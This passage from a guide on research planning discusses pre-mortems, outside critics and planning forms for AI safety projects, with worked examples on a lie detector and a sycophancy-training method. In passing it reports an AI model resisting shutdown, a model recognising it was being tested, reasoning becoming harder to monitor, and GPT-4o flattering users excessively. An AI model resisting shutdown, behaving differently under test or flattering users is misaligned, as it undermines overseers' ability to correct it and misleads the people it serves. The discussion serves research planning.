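One option is to pay outsiders a bonus for finding mistakes. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) paid students $5 for each research comparison they checked. If a second student found an error, the first lost $3 and the second gained $3. The share of errors found fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds, but repeated checking would have removed many of the errors without any bonus.

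Those students could look up the right answer in a published paper. The lie detector team could pay a similar bonus for factual errors on its route page, such as a wrong date for a regulator's consultation. But nobody can check an objection like "Managers will ignore the flag" until 2028. If the team paid for each objection it accepted, the people being criticized would decide how much the critic earned.

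Outside critics should send their objections to the team and not to its funder, so that they don't hold back for fear that people will lose their jobs.

One critic is not enough, because experts often disagree about research plans. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 model-written proposals, with four researchers scoring each. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, the researchers used as a check agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion in pairs did not improve agreement overall (it was 49% afterwards), but agreement reached 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion.

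In the transcripts, one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of the disagreements, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise. The team should therefore ask critics how sure they are, and care more about their reasons than about their verdicts.

### The brief, the attack and the reply

Each critic receives one page with the five links, the named adopter, the date and the alternative that the adopter uses now. The background section of the proposal stays out, since its purpose is to persuade. The instructions could read:

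> Assume that the detector works. It meets every target on this page and other groups have reproduced the result. Please don't suggest improvements to the experiments. Which link is most likely to fail, and how? Tell us who would do what, and when. Give your own probability for each link, assuming the earlier ones hold, and say how sure you are. What could we show you that would change your mind? Please write no more than two pages. We will keep your text unedited beside our reply.

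Unless technical researchers are told to assume that the detector works on planted lies, they will spend both pages on the experiments, which they know best. This assumption covers only link 1, so a sceptic can still argue that success on planted lies doesn't show the detector will work on larger models. The expert on the rival method can agree that the detector works and add that a list of questions works too.

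If the team asks outsiders for the weakest link instead of every objection, it can't answer only the easy ones and feel that it has dealt with the attack. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) scores critiques on several qualities, including centrality (how much the point under attack matters to the argument) and strength (how far the attack succeeds). The scoring multiplies these two because raters can't always separate them. "You tested only in English" may be a strong objection to the lie detector but is not very central to its route. "Nobody at the developer can give you access" would be both strong and central, if true.

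The team can use the probabilities to work out how much an objection matters. If the former tester puts link 3 at 30% instead of the team's 80%, and the team accepts that figure, the route's estimated probability of success falls from 33% to 0.8⁴ × 0.3, or about 12%.

The team writes a one-page reply within a week. The team can change the plan, dispute the objection with evidence, or accept the risk and say why, but it can't just promise to bear the objection in mind. The critic then writes a final paragraph, which often settles whether one side misread the other.

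Finally, somebody adds a dated entry to the written route:

> 14 January 2027. A former tester told us that access to activations takes months to arrange, and we had not asked for it. We had planned to offer the finished detector in spring 2028. We now plan to get written agreement on access by April 2027, or build a version that reads only the model's answers. Until then, we have lowered our estimate for link 3 from 80% to 50%.

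If three critics attack the route and this record stays empty, it is more likely that the team used its replies to defend itself than that the route is unusually good.

### A ready-made attack from 2023

Published criticism is free and usually sincere. For any project that studies a model's internals, an obvious choice is Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a blog post from August 2023. Segerie had given a talk on interpretability, and someone in the audience asked what the point of it was. The post began as a response to interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's list of 20 theories of impact, and rejected most of them.

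Segerie's broadest objection was that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Later work has often supported this. Simple methods matched or beat sparse autoencoders on several practical tasks, and Google DeepMind's team explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading what the model wrote. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) adds the case of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering towards users. As far as the public knows, OpenAI noticed this from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without analysing the model's internals. Potts works in interpretability and calls it a favourite research area, so this admission goes against Potts's own interests.

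Segerie also predicted that if DeepMind ever found deception in a model, it would probably have used ordinary prompting. The closest real case, the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly fits this prediction. The model's own text showed that it recognised tests, but researchers had to alter its activations to find out how much that mattered. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had suggested roughly this use of interpretability in the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, arguing that good safety evaluations would probably need it. The post had not considered this route to impact, which worked in the audit two years later.

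Segerie preferred to monitor models' written reasoning instead, and put about 60% on the hypothesis that advanced models would do their important thinking in readable text. Hubinger replied that a deceptive model doesn't have to write its deception down legibly. His doubt looks stronger now, because recent models have become harder to monitor this way.

The two sides can agree on a fact and still judge it differently. Research on induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better model designs. Segerie lists this as a harm because it makes AI more capable, while Potts lists it as a success.

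Segerie asked DeepMind and OpenAI for "a written plan of what they expect to achieve". A DeepMind researcher, speaking personally, answered that the work was mainly a bet on creating new tools that others could build alignment techniques on, but did not name anyone who would do so. DeepMind's scheme of theories of change and proxy tasks came more than two years later. There is no evidence that Segerie's post led to the scheme, but a team that had written such a plan in 2023 might have found the plan's weak points sooner.

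Segerie later wrote that some of the post's claims were wrong and became more optimistic about the field, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for steering a model through its activations. But the evidence on sparse autoencoders has been disappointing, so the original post may have been closer to the truth about them than the correction.

The replies also show how a critic can go wrong. Segerie noted that 14 of 16 final projects on one AI safety training course were about interpretability, and took this as a sign of overcrowding. The organiser answered that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, not to choose a research direction. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that many of the arguments had the form "I don't see how X", which will be true of any technique nobody has invented yet. His objection is a fair defence of open-ended research, but it doesn't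 help a team that has promised a particular developer a particular tool by June 2028.

The lie detector team can use the post by turning one of its objections into an attack on the team's own route: "If a developer ever announces that it caught a model lying, it will have caught the model by asking questions." The team then has to write a one-page reply. It still needs the former tester, though, because criticism of a whole field doesn't cover the testing team's calendar.

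### What an AI model can judge

An AI model can write an attack on the route within minutes, at almost no cost. How far to trust the attack depends on which link in the route it targets, because judging whether an experiment will work takes a different skill from judging whether anyone will use the result.

Models have become good at the experimental part. In TasteVal, a model chose experiments on eight AI research tasks and a separate coding agent ran them, with 40 hours of computing time per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

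The models got a clear score after each experiment in these tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. A project gets no score on its route to impact until the adopter decides. Jaffe and Sherburn also say that TasteVal doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving.

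Models can learn to predict results, too. Wen and colleagues took pairs of research ideas from published papers and asked which had performed better. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a paper-search tool. On 45 pairs in language research, it chose correctly 29 times (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts was right 22 times (48.9%). With so few pairs, the gap is less solid than the percentages suggest. Models from early 2025 without the special training did no better than guessing.

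Models do worse at judging a proposal's value. Baig and colleagues gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals on which one researcher had a strong preference. They estimate that experienced researchers would match that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split in political science when they compared models' proposals with published papers by the political economist James Snyder. Graders usually preferred the study designs of 2026 models to Snyder's, but found the models' questions substantially less valuable. The human graders didn't agree consistently about which questions were good, so there may be no clear standard to judge the models against.

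None of these studies measured whether anybody would use the result. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* comes closest, testing whether models can predict how quickly papers gather citations. The lie detector paper would do well by that measure because it has 140 citations, even though it has no users.

The gap may come from a lack of data. Wen and colleagues could train on thousands of published results, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly draws on public leaderboards. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at ranking management research pitches, but models improved after training on journals' publication decisions. No comparable record exists of which alignment results a testing team used and which it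 ignored. Until somebody compiles one, a model's probability for link 3 or 4 is a guess based on public writing, most of it by researchers.

Models also make some errors that a team can guard against. In TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so a team comparing two routes should ask in both orders. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Removing that question improved their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. This is another reason to send the route page without the pitch.

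Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques in their collection are disproportionately weak. They chose those critiques partly to confuse AI judges, and the models date from 2025, so the warning may not apply to current models. A model told to attack a plan is also playing devil's advocate. If Nemeth's results apply to models, which nobody has tested, the team may respond to the model's objections by thinking of reasons to continue with the plan.

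The model is still worth using before the human critics. It can look for flaws in the experiments, find published attacks on similar work and draft questions for the former tester. The tester can then spend the paid hours on what happens inside the company.

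## What ordinary planning and peer feedback miss

Few research teams rely on a pre-mortem alone. The lie detector team would also have written a proposal, met a mentor or supervisor every week and sent its paper to reviewers. If those practices already made the team ask who would use the detector, a separate pre-mortem and paid critics would add little.

The evidence on this is indirect, consisting of planning forms, one completed plan, and several counts of what papers and reviewers discuss. Quantifying the difference would require a trial that gives some research teams a pre-mortem and others only their usual forms, then compares the problems they find.

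### Two planning forms

MATS is a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. For the *Research Plan* (2024) assignment, participants in that summer's cohort described their projects in two to five pages. MATS expected this to take five to eight hours, much longer than a pre-mortem.

MATS scored research plans out of 100 points: 20 for the threat model (the danger that the project addresses), 40 for the planned activities and outputs, and 40 for the theory of change. The route to impact therefore counted as much as the work itself, so at least some research planning does consider it.

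For those 40 points, graders checked whether the route seemed reasonable and whether the plan named any key assumptions or unknowns that might affect its impact. They also looked for "failure modes" of the research activities and for results that somebody could misuse. The lie detector team could have earned credit by writing, "We assume that a developer's testing team will run the detector."

But the team wouldn't have had to do anything about the assumption its whole route depended on, not even email a tester. Graders looked for a plan to deal with each failure mode and each possible misuse, but participants only had to name their assumptions to earn the points. The failure modes were those of the research activities, so the obvious ones were technical, such as a detector that learns the style of the planted lies.

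The section on activities and outputs could have filled this gap. MATS listed stakeholder interviews among the possible activities and asked whether the outputs would provide enough information to judge the project's success. But its example outputs were papers, blog posts, policy memos, white papers and talks, so a team that promised a paper and published it could reasonably report success.

MATS also modelled the assignment on an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds AI safety work. It wanted participants to learn to explain their research "persuasively and tactfully", and it gave credit for admitting uncertainty. But people who hope to reuse a document as a grant application have little reason to dwell on the chance that their project will change nothing.

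AI Safety Camp, which helps small teams carry out safety projects, gives project leaders a template with similar questions. Applicants explain how the project would reduce risk if it succeeded, what they are assuming about AI and human society, what can go wrong, and what their backup plan is. In a separate section, they consider whether the project could make the world worse, for instance by speeding up progress in AI capabilities.

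In the template, problems such as a step that proves harder than expected belong in the project plan, and the section on downsides is only for harm. Under that section's instructions, a project has no downside risk if the worst that can realistically happen is that it does nothing.

Suppose the lie detector team fills this in. In the section on what can go wrong, it writes that the planted lies may be too easy to catch, in which case it would collect harder ones. In the section on downsides, it writes that a developer might train a model to evade the detector. Both answers are sensible. The project then goes well and no developer trains a model against the detector, but no developer uses it either. This outcome doesn't clearly belong in either section, because no step of the work went wrong and the world is no worse.

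AI Safety Camp is right that achieving nothing isn't a harm, and asking about harms in a separate section makes it harder for applicants to hide a real danger in a list of delays. But four people who spend a year on a project that achieves nothing could have spent it on one with a better route to impact.

The template's question about society is the best place to notice that a project has no adopter. A careful applicant might write "Developers will delay a launch when an outside tool raises a flag", then realise that nobody on the team knows whether this is true. A less careful applicant might write "Society will want honest AI", which hides the problem. The template also has a question about how the team will share its results, but a team can answer it by promising to put its code online, without saying who will use it.

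Applicants to the camp have to assume that the project succeeds and explain why it helped, so they will look for reasons to expect a benefit. Under the no-effect premise, they would also assume that the project succeeds, but they would look for reasons why no benefit came.

### A completed plan

A form's wording matters less if applicants think about adoption anyway. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a funding proposal revised from an application to extend a MATS project, shows how one applicant handled adoption. The project is theoretical, and the proposal argues that safety methods based on a model's internal mechanisms may stop working as AI designs change or systems begin to modify themselves.

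The proposal sets out a detailed route to impact, with separate technical and governance effects for the first two years, years two to five, and beyond five years. In the short term, policymakers would become more aware of gaps in planned regulation, and in the long term, governments and companies would put better governance frameworks into practice.

The main risks the application lists are that the existing literature is too thin, that the theory can't be made precise, and that time runs out. Each would stop the research from succeeding, and the applicant has a response to each. The risk that nobody acts on the results appears elsewhere, in the last of three "minor" assumptions, which is that governance communities will be receptive and have the power to act.

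Elsewhere in the proposal, the applicant lists the difficulty of turning theory into practical governance and proposes consulting governance experts early. But the policy work comes in the third of four phases, and the applicant notes there that they have "not yet sought" the governance researchers it depends on. If a facilitator had gone through the route to impact step by step, somebody would probably have noticed the conflict and suggested a phone call to a governance researcher in the first month.

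The technical half of the route is much stronger. Several researchers had already read the paper and expressed interest, and other researchers may well be the first adopters of a theoretical project. The applicant may also have meant by "minor" only that the assumption was likely to hold. We can't tell from one proposal how common this pattern is, but it shows that an applicant can write down the most uncertain link and still plan mainly for technical failure.

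### Forms that come closer to asking about adoption

The question most like the no-effect premise is "Who cares? If you are successful, what difference will it make?" It comes from outside AI safety, and is the fourth of eight questions that George Heilmeier, who ran the American defence research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, devised for judging research proposals. According to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, the agency still uses the eight questions for every proposed programme.

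The lie detector team can't answer that by citing the detector's accuracy on planted lies. Another question is how people do the job today and where current practice falls short, which would make the team look at the honesty checks that testers already use. A third question is what mid-term and final "exams" will show whether the project has succeeded. The mid-term could be a developer agreeing in writing to give the team access, and the final could be a developer running the detector before a launch.

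It could also set two accuracy targets and answer "Who cares?" with "Everyone who uses AI", which is true but doesn't identify anyone who would run the detector. How much the questions help depends largely on the official who reads the answers. An official who replies "Which team, and have you asked them?" gets most of the benefit of a pre-mortem on the route to impact, and does so in a few minutes.

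Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, designed a worksheet specifically for AI safety papers. Its 15 questions cover how a piece of research affects existential risk, meaning the risk of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Several bear on whether anyone will use the result:

- One asks whether the researchers failed to demonstrate their findings on leading-edge tasks or models. This covers the jump from small models to frontier models.
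- Another asks whether the approach trades off strongly against a system's capabilities or economic value. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a strong trade-off as evidence that companies won't use the method unless regulation requires it.
- A third asks whether practical systems could ever greatly outperform humans at the task. This is meant to identify work that a future human-level AI would make obsolete.

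Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the worksheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on inputs altered to fool it. The paper was a great success by academic standards, and later researchers commonly used its method as a baseline. But the method made models less accurate on ordinary inputs and considerably more expensive to train. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ticked the box for competitive pressure, and noted at the end that most real-world image classifiers did not use adversarial training.

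This is close to what happened to the lie detector. Hendrycks and Mazeika identified it by completing the worksheet, but they had the benefit of hindsight, since they could already see what companies were using. Researchers could ask the same question after their first experiments, when they know roughly how much the method reduces accuracy.

The worksheet also has a question labelled "Red Teaming", but it asks only how the work might speed up AI capabilities or bring existential risks closer. For adversarial training, the answer was that related research had improved language models. For a set of text games that test whether AI agents behave morally, the answer was that the researchers had made some widely used software more efficient. Neither answer addresses the possibility that people might ignore the work.

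Researchers can also claim indirect benefits, and the adversarial training sheet lists "safety culture" among them. It would be hard to show that a paper had no effect on safety culture. Hendrycks and Mazeika allow such answers because they think that demanding a direct link to a specific failure excludes work that makes a whole system safer. That is a fair objection to treating every project as a simple chain, but it also makes it easy for a team that promised a tool to a particular developer to claim an indirect benefit instead.

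### What papers and reviewers discuss

Researchers write papers partly to win over reviewers, so their papers are a clue to what they expect reviewers to reward. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions of 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019.

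| How the paper treated a need in society | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Did not mention one | 68% |
| Mentioned one but did not explain the connection | 17% |
| Partly explained the connection | 11% |
| Rigorously explained the connection | 4% |

Although 96% of the papers emphasised performance and 77% novelty, most didn't mention a social need, which is much easier than naming an adopter. These were general machine-learning papers, however, and alignment papers would surely mention one more often, since they usually begin with a danger to society. A paper can also leave out an adopter who exists. Birhane and colleagues found that 79% of the papers from 2018 and 2019 had ties to companies, so some researchers may have worked near the people who would use their results.

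Reviewers seem to have similar priorities. *Identifying Aspects in Peer Reviews* (Lu, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2025) used a language model to label what reviewers commented on in 1,094 reviews of 350 papers, mostly about language technology. Human checkers agreed with 91% of the labels. The most common subjects were comparison, clarity, performance, experiments and results. Impact and importance also appeared, within one of the 16 broad categories.

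The emphasis on comparison is useful, because comparison with a strong baseline exposed the weakness of sparse autoencoders. But reviewers usually ask for such a comparison after the team has spent the money.

*ReGround* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often reviewers discuss practical use. It collected reviewer comments on language-technology papers that authors had answered by pointing to something in the paper, and classified 15.6% of these comments as mainly about deployment and impact. But authors answer most criticism in other ways, and in a random sample of 200 comments left out of the collection, only six (3%) were mainly about deployment and impact.

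The collection covered about 15% of the review text that contained criticisms and suggestions. Weighting the two figures by their shares of that text gives 0.15 × 15.6% + 0.85 × 3%, or about 5% of comments. This figure overstates how often reviewers ask about adoption, because the category also includes efficiency and ethics. The estimate depends heavily on those six comments, but it would have to be far too low for adoption to be a major subject of peer review.

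Some review forms do raise the question. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at the machine-learning conference ICML and includes the review form, which had reviewers assess whether a paper advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning". *Position* (2025), which argues for using AI to support peer review, reproduces a more direct question about whether other researchers or practitioners are "likely to use the ideas or build on them". A reviewer of the lie detector paper could answer yes because other researchers will probably find it interesting, without considering whether a developer would run it.

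*CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers based largely on another leading conference's guidelines, puts broader impact in the same category as plagiarism, licensing and anonymity rules. The benchmark's designers chose this grouping, and human reviewers may see it differently. But a reviewer who treats impact as a compliance matter will check whether the paper could do harm without asking whether it will do any good.

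### Why colleagues stay silent

Colleagues hear about a project before it is finished, so they have a better chance than reviewers of saving a team from wasting a year. When none of them asks who will use the result, there are at least four possible reasons, each with a different remedy.

Peers may be too polite. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in their retrospective on the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, mention a participant who asked a staff member whether to be "more positive vs realistic" when discussing other people's projects. They also report that participants sometimes hid problems from their mentors, because the mentors decided who progressed in the programme. To address this, the programme had research managers, who were separate from the mentors, meet participants regularly. One mentor said this brought out doubts that would otherwise have reached the mentor much later, if at all.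 Private writing in a pre-mortem also helps bring out doubts that people might otherwise hide.

Colleagues may also share the team's assumptions. Most mentors in that cohort helped shape their participants' projects, and some assigned the topics. A mentor who chose the topic is badly placed to notice that its route to impact has no adopter. Ten former participants, who had learned to think about impact in the same programme, graded the research plans. They gave the theories of change a median of 32 points out of 40. The plans may well have been good, but the score measures how convincing a route looked to people from the same community, and the retrospective doesn't compare the scores with later outcomes.

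The cohort's final presentations had a similar audience of participants, alumni, staff and local AI safety researchers, and 52% of the talks were about interpretability. Few people in such an audience are likely to ask whether a developer needs another interpretability tool. The organisers asked a version of this question themselves and decided to reduce the share of interpretability work in the next cohort. A single team can get a little help from the no-effect premise and more from an outside sceptic.

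A third possibility is that nobody asked them about anything except the method. When the programme first tried out research managers, their weekly questions covered how the project was going, its main bottlenecks, the computing power it needed, and feedback for the mentor. These questions help keep a project moving, but a team can answer all four every week for a year without mentioning an adopter. People don't always stick to the list, and one participant credited a research manager with prompting them to think about their theory of change. This kind of silence is the easiest to fix, because somebody only has to ask a different question.

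Finally, colleagues may stay silent because they know nothing about the adopter. The executive in Klein's story about the corporate review knew the company's calendar and only needed a reason to mention it. A university team may have nobody with that kind of knowledge, in which case it needs an outside critic.

A pre-mortem therefore helps most with feedback softened by politeness and with questions that only address the method. It helps less with shared assumptions. It can reveal that people know too little about the adopter, but it does almost nothing to fix that.

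### Adding the question to the form

If the main problem is a missing question, the easiest remedy is to add it. MATS could have asked participants what they would do if each key assumption proved false, just as it asked what they would do about failure modes. AI Safety Camp could add a line to its template: "Suppose the project succeeds and nobody acts on the result. What is the most likely reason, and what could you do about it now?"

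This might help as much as an hour-long session, and it would reach every applicant. But a form usually has one main author, who wants the project to go ahead and can choose the least embarrassing answer. In a session, someone else may write down the reason the author would have left out.

The table compares the practices by what each one leads people to consider, since nobody has counted how often each one catches a failure. A pre-mortem with the no-effect premise deliberately rules out technical failure and harm, so a team that replaced its usual planning with one would be worse off.

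| Practice | The research fails | The result does harm | The research works but nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS research plan | Yes, with a plan to deal with it | Yes, with a plan to deal with it | Partly: participants name assumptions but need no plan for them |
| AI Safety Camp template | Yes, with a backup plan | Yes, in its own section | Partly: applicants state assumptions about society |
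| Heilmeier questions at DARPA | Yes, under risks and "exams" | Only if the applicant raises it under risks | Largely, if the reader insists on a named user |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika's worksheet | Partly: fragile results | Yes, in detail | Partly: cost to the developer, but no named adopter |
| Weekly check-ins that Rocket and colleagues describe | Yes | Not on the list of questions | Not on the list, though a manager may raise it |
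| Conference peer review | Yes, its main subject | Sometimes | Rarely, and after the work is done |
| Pre-mortem with the no-effect premise | No | No | Yes, as far as the team knows the adopter |
| Critic from the adopter's side | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, including facts the team doesn't have |

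## From the list of causes to a decision, with a worked example

After the session and the outside criticism, a team may have listed thirty causes of failure. It can't act on all of them, and if it promises to keep them in mind, it will probably act on none. For each cause, the team has to decide whether to test it now, change the plan, accept it or stop the project.

The arithmetic is easier to follow on a shorter project than the lie detector. Suppose three researchers plan to spend 26 weeks training a language model to be less sycophantic. Sycophancy includes agreeing with a user's mistake, praising weak work, and giving up a correct answer because the user insists. The team hopes a developer will use its training method on a frontier model. It has set aside the last two weeks to compare the trained model with an ordinary one that is only told not to be sycophantic, because reviewers will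 ask for that comparison.

### Sorting the causes

A cause belongs under "stop" if the team already knows it is true and no practical change would avoid it. It belongs under "test now" if the team doesn't know whether it is true and could find out with far less effort than the work at stake would take. If the team believes the cause and can weaken it with little effort, it changes the plan. The team accepts any remaining causes and writes down why.

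| Cause | Decision | Entry in the dated record |
|---|---|---|
| A simple instruction worked as well as our training | Test now | Make the comparison by 22 January 2027 |
| No developer ever tried the method | Change the plan | Spend 25 January to 5 February finding one that will |
| The method worked only on small models | Accept for now | We can't test this until we have a method; try a larger model as soon as we do |
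| Newer models flattered less anyway | Accept | We can't influence this; check each major release |

Nothing in this list went under "stop" on the day, but the first cause could end the project within two weeks.

The plan already included the comparison with a simple instruction, but scheduled it last when it should have come first. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay on planning uncertain research, describes its author's former habit of finishing the easy parts of a project and then meeting an obstacle that made them useless. The essay recommends starting with the task that is most informative per unit of time. One measure of this is the expected time saved by finding out early. If there is a 50% chance that the instruction is good enough, testing it first saves an expected 0.5 × 24 = 12 weeks.

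The essay's second measure assumes that a failure could be discovered at any moment during a task. A task that takes t weeks and succeeds with probability p then has a failure rate of −ln(p)/t. For the instruction test, this is 0.69/2, or about 0.35 per week. If the team needs 12 weeks to learn whether its training works, and gives the training a 60% chance of working, the rate is 0.51/12, or about 0.04 per week. The instruction test would therefore uncover a failure about eight times as fast. According to the essay, numbers like these are made up, but a gap this large doesn't depend on precise estimates.

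### Why the check must be able to end a project

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman discussed pre-mortems with Klein in McKinsey Quarterly's *Strategic decisions: when can you trust your gut?* He guessed that a pre-mortem on a plan about to be adopted generally "won't cause it to be abandoned", but will probably lead people to adjust it in ways that everybody recognises as beneficial.

He meant this as praise for an exercise that takes little effort and brings a large benefit. It also fits the two sessions Klein described in detail, since one team switched to a faster algorithm and the other changed its timetable. Nobody seems to have counted how often a pre-mortem ends a project.

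In the same interview, Kahneman said that executives listen to his ideas with interest but don't want to apply any of them except the pre-mortem, which they love. He attributed their reluctance to leaders not wanting anyone to question their decisions. The pre-mortem may be popular partly because it doesn't question the main decision, though Kahneman didn't make that connection himself.

Adjustments are often enough when a company has good reasons to build something and needs to build it better, but not when a research project's route to impact has failed. For example, if adding one sentence to a model's instructions reduces flattery as much as six months of training, a clearer paper and an extra workshop won't make the training worthwhile. A team can always find something to adjust, so if a check allows only adjustments, the team will never conclude that it should stop the project.

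Kahneman also wanted organisations to let people discover that an idea is bad "before the whole machinery is committed to it". A team can do this and still promise, as advised earlier, that nobody will decide the project's future during the session. It can use the session only to list possible causes of failure, then use a test two weeks later to decide whether to continue.

### The estimate before and after the session

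Each researcher writes down a probability for every link without seeing the others' figures. Kahneman recommends this because people who hear one another's estimates tend to repeat one another's errors. The team then agrees on one figure for each link. The figures below are invented, and each is the probability that a link holds if all the links above it hold.

| Link | Invented probability |
|---|---|
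| A simple instruction does not already solve the problem | 0.5 |
| The training method works | 0.6 |
| It carries over to frontier models | 0.5 |
| A developer tries it | 0.3 |
| The gain would not have come anyway | 0.5 |

The chance of impact is the product of all five:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0225

So the original plan has a 2.25% chance of making a difference. It takes 26 weeks whatever happens, because the team learns about the simple instruction only at the end.

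The session leads to two changes. The team moves the instruction test to the first two weeks and stops if the instruction is good enough. Otherwise, the team spends two extra weeks recruiting a developer before it trains anything. It thinks the recruiting will raise the fourth probability from 0.3 to 0.5. The chance of impact becomes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375.

The project's expected duration also falls. The team always spends two weeks on the test. There is a 50% chance that it then spends two weeks recruiting and completes the remaining 24 weeks of the original plan, so the expected duration is 2 + 0.5 × 26 = 15 weeks.

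| Plan | Chance of impact | Expected weeks | Chance per expected week | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.25% | 26 | 0.09% | 1 |
| Early test only | 2.25% | 2 + 0.5 × 24 = 14 | 0.16% | 1.9 times |
| Early test and recruiting | 3.75% | 15 | 0.25% | 2.9 times |

The early test doesn't raise the chance that this project makes a difference. It helps only by freeing an average of 12 weeks, and only if the team spends them on something worthwhile. Recruiting extends a project that survives from 26 weeks to 28, but raises the chance that it makes a difference.

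The figure of 2.9 depends on how much the recruiting achieves, which is also the number the team knows least about:

| Chance that a developer tries the method, after recruiting | Chance of impact | Chance per expected week, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (recruiting achieves nothing) | 2.25% | 1.7 times |
| 40% | 3% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.75% | 2.9 times |
| 60% | 4.5% | 3.5 times |

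If the recruiting achieves nothing, the team would have done better with the early test alone. But recruiting only needs to raise the chance from 30% to a little over 32% to be worth doing. The early test is even safer, because it was already in the plan and the team loses nothing by doing it first.

The recruiting could also give the team a reason to end the project. Suppose two weeks of conversations gave a clear yes or no, with an even chance of each, and the team stopped after a no. The expected time spent would fall to 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 24 = 9 weeks, and the chance of impact per week would rise to 4.8 times the original. Real answers are less clear, because a developer who says no in February may say yes in July, when there is a result to look at, and one who says yes may have reorganised by then. Even so, being allowed to stop could help the team more than the recruiting itself.

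The team should ask developers which measurement would decide the matter. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, tests with a small number of users seemed to show that users liked it. According to the OpenAI statement quoted in Willison (2025), some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A developer that relies on such user tests might reject a model because it flatters users less.

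### What the two-week test should measure

The same episode shows that an instruction can have a large effect. Late on a Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and said this mitigated much of the harm. OpenAI began returning to the earlier model the next day, 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

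More elaborate methods don't always beat a system prompt. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes a method that reduces flattery by adjusting features inside a model. On 50 test scenarios, the method and the strongest system prompt both scored 0.33, where lower is better. The paper presents the method as much more efficient than the prompt. That could be a good reason to use it, but a team relying on it should list efficiency, not reduced flattery, as its advantage over prompting in the written route to impact.

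The test has to include good instructions as well as the obvious one. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried several on three models in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). Telling a model not to be sycophantic helped, but telling it to turn the user's statement into a question before answering helped more. For example, "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta" becomes "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" A team that tried only the first instruction might conclude too early that instructions don't work, and then spend 24 weeks trying to beat a weak baseline.

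It also has to measure more than flattery. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user put pressure on eight current models over five messages each. An AI judge gave the conversations two scores, one for flattery and one for whether the model acknowledged what the user had shared without exaggerating it or taking over the user's decisions. Here, "coldness" means a failure on the second score.

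An instruction to put accuracy first cut flattery sharply in all eight models, but coldness rose in all eight, significantly so in five. The researchers then wrote a balanced prompt that also asked for warmth, and tried it on four models. These are the failure rates for two of them:

| Model and failure | Usual prompt | Accuracy prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, flattery | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
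| Gemini 3.8 Flash, coldness | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, flattery | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, coldness | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

Whether a simple instruction "already solves the problem" depends on the model and the team's standard. If the team requires only that flattery be below 10%, the accuracy prompt solves the problem for both models and the project ends. If the team also requires that the prompt not make the model colder, the project ends for a model like GPT-6 Astra but continues for one like Gemini 3.8 Flash.

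Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the balanced prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. But a competing team would tune its prompt too, so the balanced prompt is a fair baseline for a method that takes six months.

The three researchers could use FIGS itself, since its scenarios, simulated user and judge are public. They shouldn't train on it, though. Pulipaka and colleagues intend the benchmark only for evaluation, and warn that a model trained to score well with the judge would learn that judge's interpretation of ten rules.

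### Tripwires, and who decides

The test becomes a tripwire once the team writes down, before seeing any results, what it will do about them:

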